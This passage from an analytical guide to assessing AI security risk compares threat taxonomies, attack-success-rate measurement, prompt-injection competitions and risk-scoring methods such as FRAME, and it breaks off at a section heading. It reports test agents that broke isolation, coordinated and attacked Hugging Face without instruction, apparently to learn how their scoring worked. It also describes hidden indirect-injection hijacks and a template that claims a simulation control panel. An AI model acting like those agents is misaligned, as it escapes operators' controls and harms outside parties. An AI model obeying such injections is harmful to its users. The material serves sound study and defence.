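If defences keep the count down, poorly defended systems should suffer many injections, whereas if the danger is overrated, attackers should mostly fail, or not bother, even where there are no defences. It seems unlikely that the attack fails for technical reasons, given the demonstrations on email programs that Vassilev and colleagues describe and David C's argument that language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. But the danger may still be overrated if the attack works and few criminals have found it worth the trouble, much as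 few people have bothered to put stickers on stop signs. To test that possibility, OWASP would need to know how many attempts firms block, or how incidents divide between well and poorly defended systems, and a total of public incidents doesn't include either figure.

OWASP's explanation could also excuse a low count for any weakness that people worry about. Its supporters don't quite agree on the details. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign that defences are working. Steve Wilson, a founder of the project, said that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than the models are learning to detect them. Both could be right if most of the protection comes from limits around the model, such as a rule that the worker must approve outgoing mail.

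Record-keeping may account for part of the gap. The planted email may go unreported, or someone may report only that an AI assistant leaked contracts, because the victim never found the hidden text. Even with the full story, a classifier that gives each incident a single label might file it under sensitive information disclosure. OWASP would then count incidents caused by prompt injection in other categories.

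There is good evidence that the attack works and that nobody has a complete fix, but much weaker evidence that it deserves first place. The vote and the count may also measure different risks. Practitioners may be judging what would happen if firms relaxed their safeguards, while the incidents show the harm that gets past existing ones. The count therefore gives little reassurance to a firm with no safeguards, because it comes partly from firms that have them. For a firm whose assistant can only save drafts, the largest residual risk may be further down the list.

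### One attack under three violations

Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under three headings (availability, integrity and privacy) because the headings are the attacker's goals, the entries are his methods, and one method can serve several goals. The stranger's email could send the assistant on an endless search, make it give the worker false information, or make it leak her mail. The attack has the same code number, NISTAML.015, under all three headings.

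The index isn't consistent about this. Model poisoning has three different codes, one each under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. The index has 36 entries for predictive and generative systems but only 23 different codes. A supplier who claims to have tested for "indirect prompt injection" may therefore have tested for only one of three attacker goals. Evidence that the assistant doesn't leak mail is only weak evidence that the same kind of email can't run up its bill, because different safeguards prevent the two outcomes.

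### Harm without an attacker

OWASP includes misinformation, which it defines broadly enough to cover any false or unsupported output that seems credible and influences a decision. The causes include ambiguous prompts and language models' ordinary tendency to make things up. If the assistant gives the wrong renewal date for a contract, the worker may lose the contract even though nobody attacked the system. NIST's taxonomy leaves out such faults.

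Both choices are defensible. OWASP writes for developers, who have to prevent the loss whatever caused it, and errors can do more damage now that agents act on model outputs. Invicti gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a security flaw that a coding assistant reported but that doesn't exist. NIST's narrower scope suits anyone estimating likelihood, since accidents and attacks need different estimates.

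The difference also affects how to interpret the incident figures. Invicti reports that misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, the widest gap on the list. Models make mistakes constantly without an attacker, whereas each prompt injection requires a person to write it and choose a target. One would therefore expect more incidents of misinformation than of prompt injection, even if a typical injection did far more harm.

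### Agents that break limits without instruction

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and according to METR they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

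NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover this incident. It leaves break-ins like the one at Hugging Face to ordinary cybersecurity, and it leaves out failures with no outside adversary, such as the failure of OpenAI's own system. ATLAS names many of the steps an intruder takes, but MITRE designed it for attacks on AI systems, and here the AI system was the intruder. OWASP's "excessive agency" category comes closer because it doesn't require an attacker. However, OWASP attributes excessive agency to developers who give a model too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and these agents got past limits that OpenAI had set. The "rogue agents" category in OWASP's list for agents is probably the best fit.

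The classification matters because the usual ways of estimating likelihood don't work well here. Past failure rates are a poor guide because a blocked agent may try one route after another, which ordinary faults don't do. Estimating likelihood from an adversary's intent and choice of target doesn't work either, since the developer didn't know that its agents would have a target. The assessor has to test both how often the agents try to get around a limit and how well the limit holds.

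In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices deal with agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules and safeguards. The agencies adapted the practices partly from NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents, and group them under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. One practice is to confirm that the agents are contained before they resume work.

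Sorting by phase of response lets staff act before they know the cause. Suppose the office worker's employer sees her assistant sending contracts to an unknown address. The assistant may be following a stranger's hidden instruction or acting without one, and nobody can tell which until someone has read everything it processed. Either way, the employer should first stop it from sending mail. But the practices are for developers training and testing models, so the employer would have to adapt them.

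### What an assessor can do with a classification

A scheme works well as a checklist, especially when combined with another. The assessor of the review ranker could look for attackers she has missed using NIST's capabilities, and for weak points using the Berryville components. OWASP's list for language models would help her less because the ranker isn't one, though poisoning still threatens it. For the email assistant, she could start from OWASP's list and use ATLAS to work out where each attack could be stopped.

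Schemes also let people compare findings, with some care. The 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that maps its ten weaknesses to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, NIST's general guidance on AI risk and OWASP's own vulnerability scoring system. Invicti notes that the appendix names the version of each framework, which matters because one of them changes every month. A mapping shows only that two categories overlap. OWASP's "prompt injection", for example, covers both direct and indirect forms, which NIST lists separately.

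No scheme gives the likelihood or severity of an attack on a particular system. OWASP's ranking comes closest, but it describes language-model applications in general. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable because that depends on the application. The planted email has the same NIST code whether the assistant can send mail by itself or only save drafts.

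## Attack success rates and what they say about likelihood

To estimate likelihood, an assessor needs to know how often people will attack the system and how often they will succeed. Testers usually measure success with an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of targets, for which the attack achieves its stated goal.

The "or" in that definition allows the same test to produce very different success rates. Say a tester picks five harmful goals for the email assistant, such as forwarding contracts or deleting old mail, and writes 20 hostile emails for each. Nine emails achieve the first goal, two the second, one the third, and none the last two. She can truthfully report a success rate of 12% (12 of 100 emails) or 60% (3 of 5 goals). If she counts only the first email she wrote for each goal, and one of those five worked, she can report 20%.

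### Why published rates are hard to compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a clinical trial estimates how many patients a drug would save. That probability depends on the attacker's goals, the criterion for success, the conditions of the attack and the rule for combining several tries into one result. Comparing rates from tests that differ on these points is like comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another, and a larger sample doesn't fix the mismatch.

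Their clearest example is an earlier study of jailbreaks of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The testers generated one reply to each harmful request for the rival method. For their own method, they generated 392 replies per request, under 49 settings, and had a scoring program pick the most promising one. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include a harmful one 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method is better.

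Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests from another study, with no jailbreak, to a small version of Llama 2. They sent each request 50 times, with the randomness of the model's replies set very high. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should first check that it beats asking the plain question 50 times.

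The goals can also be poorly chosen. Those 160 requests were supposed to break the usage policies of the large AI companies, yet one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests filed under political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original study had cited its success rate of over 80% in that category as evidence that OpenAI's prohibition didn't work.

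Finally, somebody has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and in large tests this *judge* is usually another program. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. On the first model, the judge recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The measured rates differ only because the judge makes different mistakes on each model.

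Judge errors matter even more when attacks rarely succeed, as is now the case against the best models. If the true success rate is 0.5%, a judge that recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 1% of failed ones as successes will give a measured rate of about 1.4%, and more than two-thirds of the successes it counts will be false.

### Repeated tries

The formula for repeated attempts at data extraction applies to any attack whose tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, that is 9.6% for ten tries and 63% for 100. A system with a true rate of 1% will show no successes in 300 tries about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a test with that result still can't rule out a rate close to 1%. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3/n, with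 95% confidence, after n tries without a success. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tries without a success.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attack on its Claude Opus 5 browser agent across 129 scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one independent try, the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to 2.3%, and this limit applies only to attacks like the ones Anthropic used.

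Independence can fail in several ways, which push the answer in different directions.

Some targets are easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all assistants never fall for a certain email, and the other half fall for it 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, and putting that into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n suggests that after 100 tries on each assistant, the attacker will have succeeded against 63% of them. The correct figure is 43%. Whenever the chances vary between targets, using their average in the formula overestimates the success of repeated tries.

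Attackers learn from failed attempts, which has the opposite effect. Someone who sees why the first 50 emails failed will write a better fifty-first, so the success rate of early attempts understates that of later ones.

Many targets also share one model. If a hostile email has a separate 1% chance of working on each of 1,000 office workers, about ten of them will lose their contracts. If there is instead a 1% chance that the wording works on the model every time, there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is the same in both cases, but an insurer would care very much about the difference.

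### The agent-hijacking tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a paper from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first published in January 2025, shows how much a success rate depends on the attack. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and some of the data the agent reads contains instructions to do something harmful. The attack counts as a success if the agent follows those instructions.

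The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks better than most models, with the strongest attack succeeding 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the simulated office tasks. When they tried these attacks on tasks they had held back, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the target setting.

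An assessor who read only the first figure would have estimated the chance of harm at about one in nine. The model was the same throughout. Studies in which adaptive attacks broke published defences show a similar gap.

CAISI also compared five harmful tasks, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Another task, running a malicious program, often succeeded and would let an attacker do almost anything afterwards. Stealing data in bulk succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a harmless email. The average weighs all five tasks equally, so an assessor should ask for the rate on each one.

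When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached practically 100%. At least one task must therefore have had a very low chance of success per try, since even a 5% chance grows to 72% over 25 tries.

### The competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger test, a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

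Success was defined more strictly than in CAISI's tests. In most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about 53% of those cases, so the published success rate is 8.5%. An assessor who counts a stolen contract as harm whether or not the user notices should start from the 16%.

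Whether we count attempts or targets makes an even bigger difference. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed and participants had spread them evenly, attacks would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, or attracted fewer attempts.

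The attempts were also far from independent. One template, based on the claim that the model was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes on 21 scenarios and nine models. The four most widely applicable groups of near-identical attacks each came from a different person. Dziemian and colleagues give narrow margins of error for some of their rates, for example 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that call software tools. If a few skilled people had not taken part, the rates could have changed by more than these margins.

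Unlike a criminal, the attackers could see the whole conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability within a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. "Upper bound" seems too strong. The attackers' information supports the term, but three weeks and a modest prize don't guarantee that anyone found the best attack, and CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% took only one dedicated exercise.

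The organisers also selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. A low success rate among ordinary attackers is therefore a poor guide to the threat from the few who can beat the strongest model, since their attacks are likely to work on nearly all the other models.

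*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. It calls the US partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently CAISI's new name.

### What the laboratories publish

Developers publish success rates in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model on a different Gray Swan test, bringing its published rates to at least six.

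| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | All attempts in the competition |
| 2.5% | Reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model in the competition |
| 4.7% | One try with a very strong attack on the other test |
| 33.6% | At least one success in ten tries on the other test |
| 35% | Competition scenarios in which any attempt succeeded |
| 63% | At least one success in 100 tries on the other test |

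None of these figures contradicts another. A salesman could quote the first and a critic the last, both correctly.

More recent system cards give results for one attempt and for many. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The last column below shows what the formula for independent attempts predicts.

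| Model | One try | Many tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI's five tasks) | 57% | 80% in 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (graphical interface) | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

In every row the formula's figure is too high, as one would expect if some targets are much harder than others. An assessor who has only a one-try rate can use the formula as a cautious estimate for an attacker who repeats the same kind of attack, but not for one who improves the attack along the way.

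The table gives a single-try success rate of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 0.2% for Opus 5, but these rates may not be comparable because the Opus 4.5 figures seem to come from an older test. TechFeed reports that the Opus 5 test, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced one on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. Only the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly uses the same test, and it shows a fall from 0.5% to 0.2%.

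Tests become less informative in this way because developers train against known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests of robustness, so the company trained a model to invent new attacks. NIST (2026) describes a similar step by CAISI, whose automated system searches for attacks by trial and selection and measures how much effort each model takes to exploit. CAISI took this step because security benchmarks "often overestimate models' robustness against adaptive attackers". Effort is probably more useful to an assessor than a success rate, since she can compare it with the effort an attacker would be willing to make.

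Comparing companies is harder still. In mid-2026, a VentureBeat survey found that Anthropic had tested four kinds of use, such as coding and web browsing, and reported figures for repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of use, against known attacks, and Google had published no prompt injection figures for its models. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. A buyer would need to know how many attempts and which attacks produced the 2.87% figure before comparing it with the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.

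An independent tester who runs the same attacks on everybody's models avoids much of this. Gray Swan began doing so publicly in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on Gray Swan's tracker, attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. But press reports can omit the number of attempts. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the 2.3% as an attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks. A reader who took it for the chance per attempt and applied the formula would wrongly conclude that 15 attempts succeed 30% of the time.

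### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. Several methods are meant to predict from the smaller test how the model will behave at that scale.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the fact that targets differ. They make n attempts at each harmful goal and record how often each goal gives way. They then fit a smooth curve, called a Beta distribution, to the spread of success rates across goals. If ASR(N) is the share of goals achieved within N tries, the fitted curve gives

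ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)ᵃ

where a measures how quickly the resistant goals give way. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 can illustrate the formula. Going from 10 tries to 100 reduced the share of failures from 66.4% to 37%, which corresponds to an a of about 0.25. The next tenfold increase would then reduce it to about 21%, so 1,000 tries would succeed 79% of the time.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of jailbreak, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. Its flaw is that it gives a zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 tries.

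They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Random changes to spelling and capitalization did worse than a specially trained attacking model on the first try, but did better by the fifteenth.

Their formula assumes that attempts at the same goal are independent and that the mix of goals stays the same. It also implies that an attacker will eventually achieve every goal, because the last term shrinks towards zero as N grows. That may be reasonable when the model's refusals are the only barrier, but not when the software around the model makes the action impossible.

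Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the worst requests rather than typical ones. For each test request, they estimate the probability, which may be tiny, that the model responds with the forbidden behaviour. They plot the ten highest probabilities, suitably transformed, against the number of requests it took to find one that high. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to predict rare floods, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend this line to forecast the highest probability among more requests. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in requests divides the logarithm of the highest untransformed probability by a constant.

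A hypothetical example shows why this can be alarming. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of succeeding and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has halved, and if the straight line holds, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then have a 10⁻² probability of succeeding, and the worst in 100,000 would succeed about once in ten tries. In a test of 1,000 requests, almost certainly none would have succeeded.

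Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%. The forecasts use only ten data points and assume that requests after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model, which their experiments did not cover. Their largest check covered 1,000 times as many requests as the test, so a forecast for billions of requests also assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the range they checked.

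Other methods estimate the tiny probability of failure on a given request with fewer samples. *Importance sampling* uses an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often. The tester samples replies from the copy, weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, and averages over all the replies, counting harmless ones as zero. If half the copy's replies are harmful and each is 5,000 times less probable under the original, the original's failure rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates at about that level from 500 samples. Sampling the original model directly would take about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The estimate can be wrong if the original misbehaves in ways that the copy rarely does.

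In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not from an altered copy. As the replies grow, they shift effort towards the unfinished ones that seem to be heading for the forbidden result. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also works in steps, but on the model's internal values instead of its text. According to the paper, its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that a fitted description of those values is accurate.

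All these methods estimate what would happen if someone drew many more requests or replies from a source like the one already tested. In CAISI's tests, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% when the source of the attacks changed, and no amount of extra sampling from the standard attacks would have predicted the increase.

### How often anyone will attack

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. Anthropic measured a 0.2% success rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 5. At that rate, if the customers of an email assistant built on the model receive 100 hostile emails a year, the expected number of hijackings is 0.2. If they receive a million, it is 2,000. An assessor who doesn't know which of these volumes is right is uncertain about the expected number of hijackings by a factor of 10,000, much more than the factor of 2.5 by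 which Anthropic reduced it between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low attack success rate matters when agents process thousands of outside documents a day. The expected number of successful attacks depends on how many of those documents are hostile, so multiplying a 0.5% success rate by the number of incoming emails wrongly assumes that every sender is an attacker.

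Incident databases leave out attacks that nobody noticed, explained or reported, so prompt injection's place outside the top ten in OWASP's collection is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. If attackers hijack 1,000 assistants in a year, a fifth of the victims notice, a third of those trace the harm to hidden text and a tenth of those report it, the database will contain about seven cases. If better logs then help half of the victims to notice, the count will rise to about 17 even if the number of attacks stays the same.

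The concealed hijackings in Gray Swan's competition suggest that the first of these shares is low. Participants had to hide the attack from the user, so their results show that concealment is possible, but not how many criminals would bother. Databases can also err in the other direction by listing weaknesses nobody has exploited. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cross mentions, could leak data through a hidden instruction without any action by the user. Its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities establishes that the flaw existed, but not whether a criminal ever used it.

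Researchers have sometimes studied attackers directly. For systems that classify images, examples include the cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier and the masks held up to face checks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, argues from evidence of this kind that real attackers mostly use simple methods. For language models, the best recent counts concern copying. Anthropic could report more than 16 million requests from three laboratories because every request passed through its own servers. Indirect prompt injection is much harder to count because a company has no such record of hostile text on other people's web pages and in their mailboxes. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are becoming more sophisticated and now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions,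 according to iAfrica. His warning doesn't indicate how many attackers there are.

Practitioners' opinions fill part of the gap, but OWASP's vote, for example, records what people worry about rather than how often attacks happen. Surveys that ask companies whether they have been attacked have the same weakness as incident databases, because companies can report only the attacks they noticed. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked developers and security researchers how to detect incidents after an agent's release and how to track the volume of agents' traffic on the open internet. About 400 responses had arrived by late March. Respondents can describe methods and cases, but because they chose to answer, they aren't a representative sample for calculating attack frequency.

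An assessor can better estimate how often her own system is attacked once it is running. Suppose a detector on the email assistant flags 30 messages in a month that a human reader confirms contain hostile instructions. She then sends the assistant some hostile messages of her own, and the detector catches 60% of them. If real attackers' messages are about as hard to detect as hers, roughly 50 arrived that month. Before release she has no such count, and would have to borrow one from a similar product whose maker keeps good records and will share them.

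Even an accurate count of attack attempts can go out of date when the system changes. An assistant that can only save drafts may typically receive fifty hostile emails a month, since an attacker gains very little by hijacking it. If its maker lets it pay invoices, attackers stand to gain much more at the same success rate, so the maker should expect more hostile emails.

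## Risk scores: combining likelihood and severity

An assessor with estimates of likelihood and severity for a dozen attacks still has to decide which to deal with first. If both estimates are in real units, she can multiply them to get an *expected loss*. Suppose the review shop expects 20 serious attempts a year to get a fake review onto the first page, half of them succeed, and each success costs £400 in refunds. The expected loss is 20 × 0.5 × £400, or £4,000 a year, which she can compare with the price of a defence.

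Few assessors have such numbers, so many rate each attack's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. The shop might end up with these two rows:

| Threat | Likelihood rating | Chance this year | Severity rating | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers push fake reviews | 5 | 90% | 2 | £10,000 | 10 | £9,000 |
| A rival copies the model | 2 | 2% | 4 | £1 million | 8 | £20,000 |

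The scores rank the fake reviews first, although copying has more than twice the expected loss. The severity rating rises by 2 between the rows, while the loss rises a hundredfold. Ratings like these are *ordinal*, meaning they show the order of things but not how far apart they are, so arithmetic on them can rank risks in the wrong order. Published scoring methods are more elaborate, but most also start from ratings.

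### From a questionnaire to a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes an automated method for owners who know their system well but have never studied attacks on machine learning. Its six real test systems include a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site, much like the imagined ranker.

The owner describes the system, chooses one attacker and answers 33 questions. Eleven cover severity, such as how bad it would be if an attacker could get reviews of his choice ranked wrongly. Eighteen cover what the attacker can do and what hinders him, such as how easily he can submit reviews and how often the site retrains its model. The other four cover the type of model and data. ChatGPT rewrites the general questions to suit the system. For example, a question about compromising the labelling procedure becomes one about influencing how reviews are labelled, such as through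 "helpful" feedback. The software converts the answers on severity and security to numbers between 0 and 1.

A fixed table links each of nearly 80 types of attack to the conditions it depends on, which Shapira and colleagues call feasibility factors. The software multiplies the factor scores for each attack:

F(a) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

An attacker might keep rewording a review and watching its position. His attack depends on how easily he can submit reviews, how closely the site checks them, how much feedback he gets and how much the engineers have processed the inputs by hand. If these factors are scored 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 (invented numbers), F is 0.125. Separate rules set the final score to zero if an attack needs something this attacker can't have, such as the model's confidence scores.

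The software next takes the logarithm of F and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

N(a) = (log(F(a) + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among the listed attacks, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If F ranges from 0.001 to 0.5 across the list and ε is negligible, an F of 0.125 gives an N of 0.78.

N is then multiplied by a success rate, SR, drawn from published research. To collect these rates, Shapira and colleagues searched for papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences and had ChatGPT-4o extract the details of each attack. The software looks for records of the same attack on a similar system. If it finds none, it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives looser matches less weight.

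The product N × SR is the attack's likelihood, L. The software calculates L separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a sticker in front of a camera, and combines them as 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂). The final score is

S(a) = 10 × L × I

where I stands for impact and S can't exceed 10. With an N of 0.78, a success rate of 80%, no physical version of the attack and an impact of 0.9, S is about 5.6.

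For the real review model, the chosen attacker posed as a buyer and submitted reviews. These were the top five attacks before and after *adversarial retraining*, a defence that trains the model on attacked examples.

| Attack | Property | Score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording reviews and watching their position | Integrity | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Preparing reviews on a substitute model | Integrity | 5.593 | 1.678 |
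| Finding slow reviews by timing how long they take to appear | Availability | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Preparing slow reviews on a substitute model | Availability | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Copying the model by watching the ranking | Privacy | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The order is plausible. The owners agreed that integrity mattered most, and they thought availability attacks were less serious because someone would soon notice them. The third decimal place means very little, since most of the answers used to calculate the scores are choices from a few options such as "easy" and "very easy".

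### Checking the impact formula

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the severity of each kind of harm an attack causes. The paper gives its impact as

I(a) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

and describes I as increasing with the number and severity of the harms. But this formula does the opposite. A single harm of severity 0.2 gives an impact of 0.8, while one of severity 0.9 gives 0.1. A second harm of severity 0.9 lowers the impact to 0.01. An attack with the worst possible severity has no impact at all, so its risk score is zero.

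Shapira and colleagues probably meant

I(a) = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

which gives 0.9 for one harm of severity 0.9 and 0.99 for two. Their published results support this reading. The score of 5.984 requires an impact of at least 0.598, because likelihood can't exceed 1. Under the printed formula, the owners would have had to rate the severity of wrongly ranked reviews at 0.4 or lower, yet they called integrity attacks the greatest risk to their platform. The mistake is therefore probably in the paper and not in the software. Nobody outside the project can confirm this by recalculating the scores, since Shapira and colleagues kept the owners' answers confidential. Anyone who builds a tool from the printed formula will put the most damaging attacks at the bottom of the list.

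### Scores that depend on the rest of the list

The rescaling step causes a subtler problem. For example, two systems might face the same three attacks, with each attack ten times less feasible on the second system.

| Attack | F, open system | N, open system | F, guarded system | N, guarded system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Poisoning | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Copying the model | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |

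After rescaling, the systems look identical. The easiest attack on any list gets an N of 1, however hard it is, and the hardest gets 0, even if a determined attacker could manage it. Adding a nearly impossible attack to the list also raises the scores of all the others except the easiest, because it lowers the minimum F. In the earlier example, where F was 0.125, lowering the minimum from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises N from 0.78 to 0.84, even though neither the attack nor the system has changed.

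FRAME's scores are therefore suitable, at best, for ordering the attacks on one system. A 6 for one model and a 4 for another don't show which model needs attention first. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless compare scores between systems, and suggest that the owner of a product with several models could score each one separately and merge the results into a single list.

The rewording attack scored 7.48 on both an email malware filter and a model that ranks product photographs. On the review model it scored 5.984, which is exactly 0.8 × 7.48. FRAME would produce these scores if the attack was the easiest on all three lists, the software used the same published success rate of 74.8% each time, and the owners' severity answers converted to 1, 1 and 0.8. In that case, one severity answer would account for the entire difference between the three scores, even though the systems process email,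 photographs and reviews. The owners' answers are confidential, so this is an inference from the arithmetic and could be wrong.

Multiplying the factors also gives lower scores to attacks that the table describes in more detail. The rewording attack has four factors when carried out digitally, whereas some kinds of poisoning have nine, including access to the data, access to the labels and how often the owner retrains. If every factor scores 0.8, the product is 0.41 for the rewording attack and 0.13 for the poisoning. Some of that difference is real, because an attack that depends on more conditions is usually harder. But the nine conditions aren't independent. On the review site, for example, a patient agency with a few thousand voting accounts has already met several of them at once.

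### Counting the success rate twice

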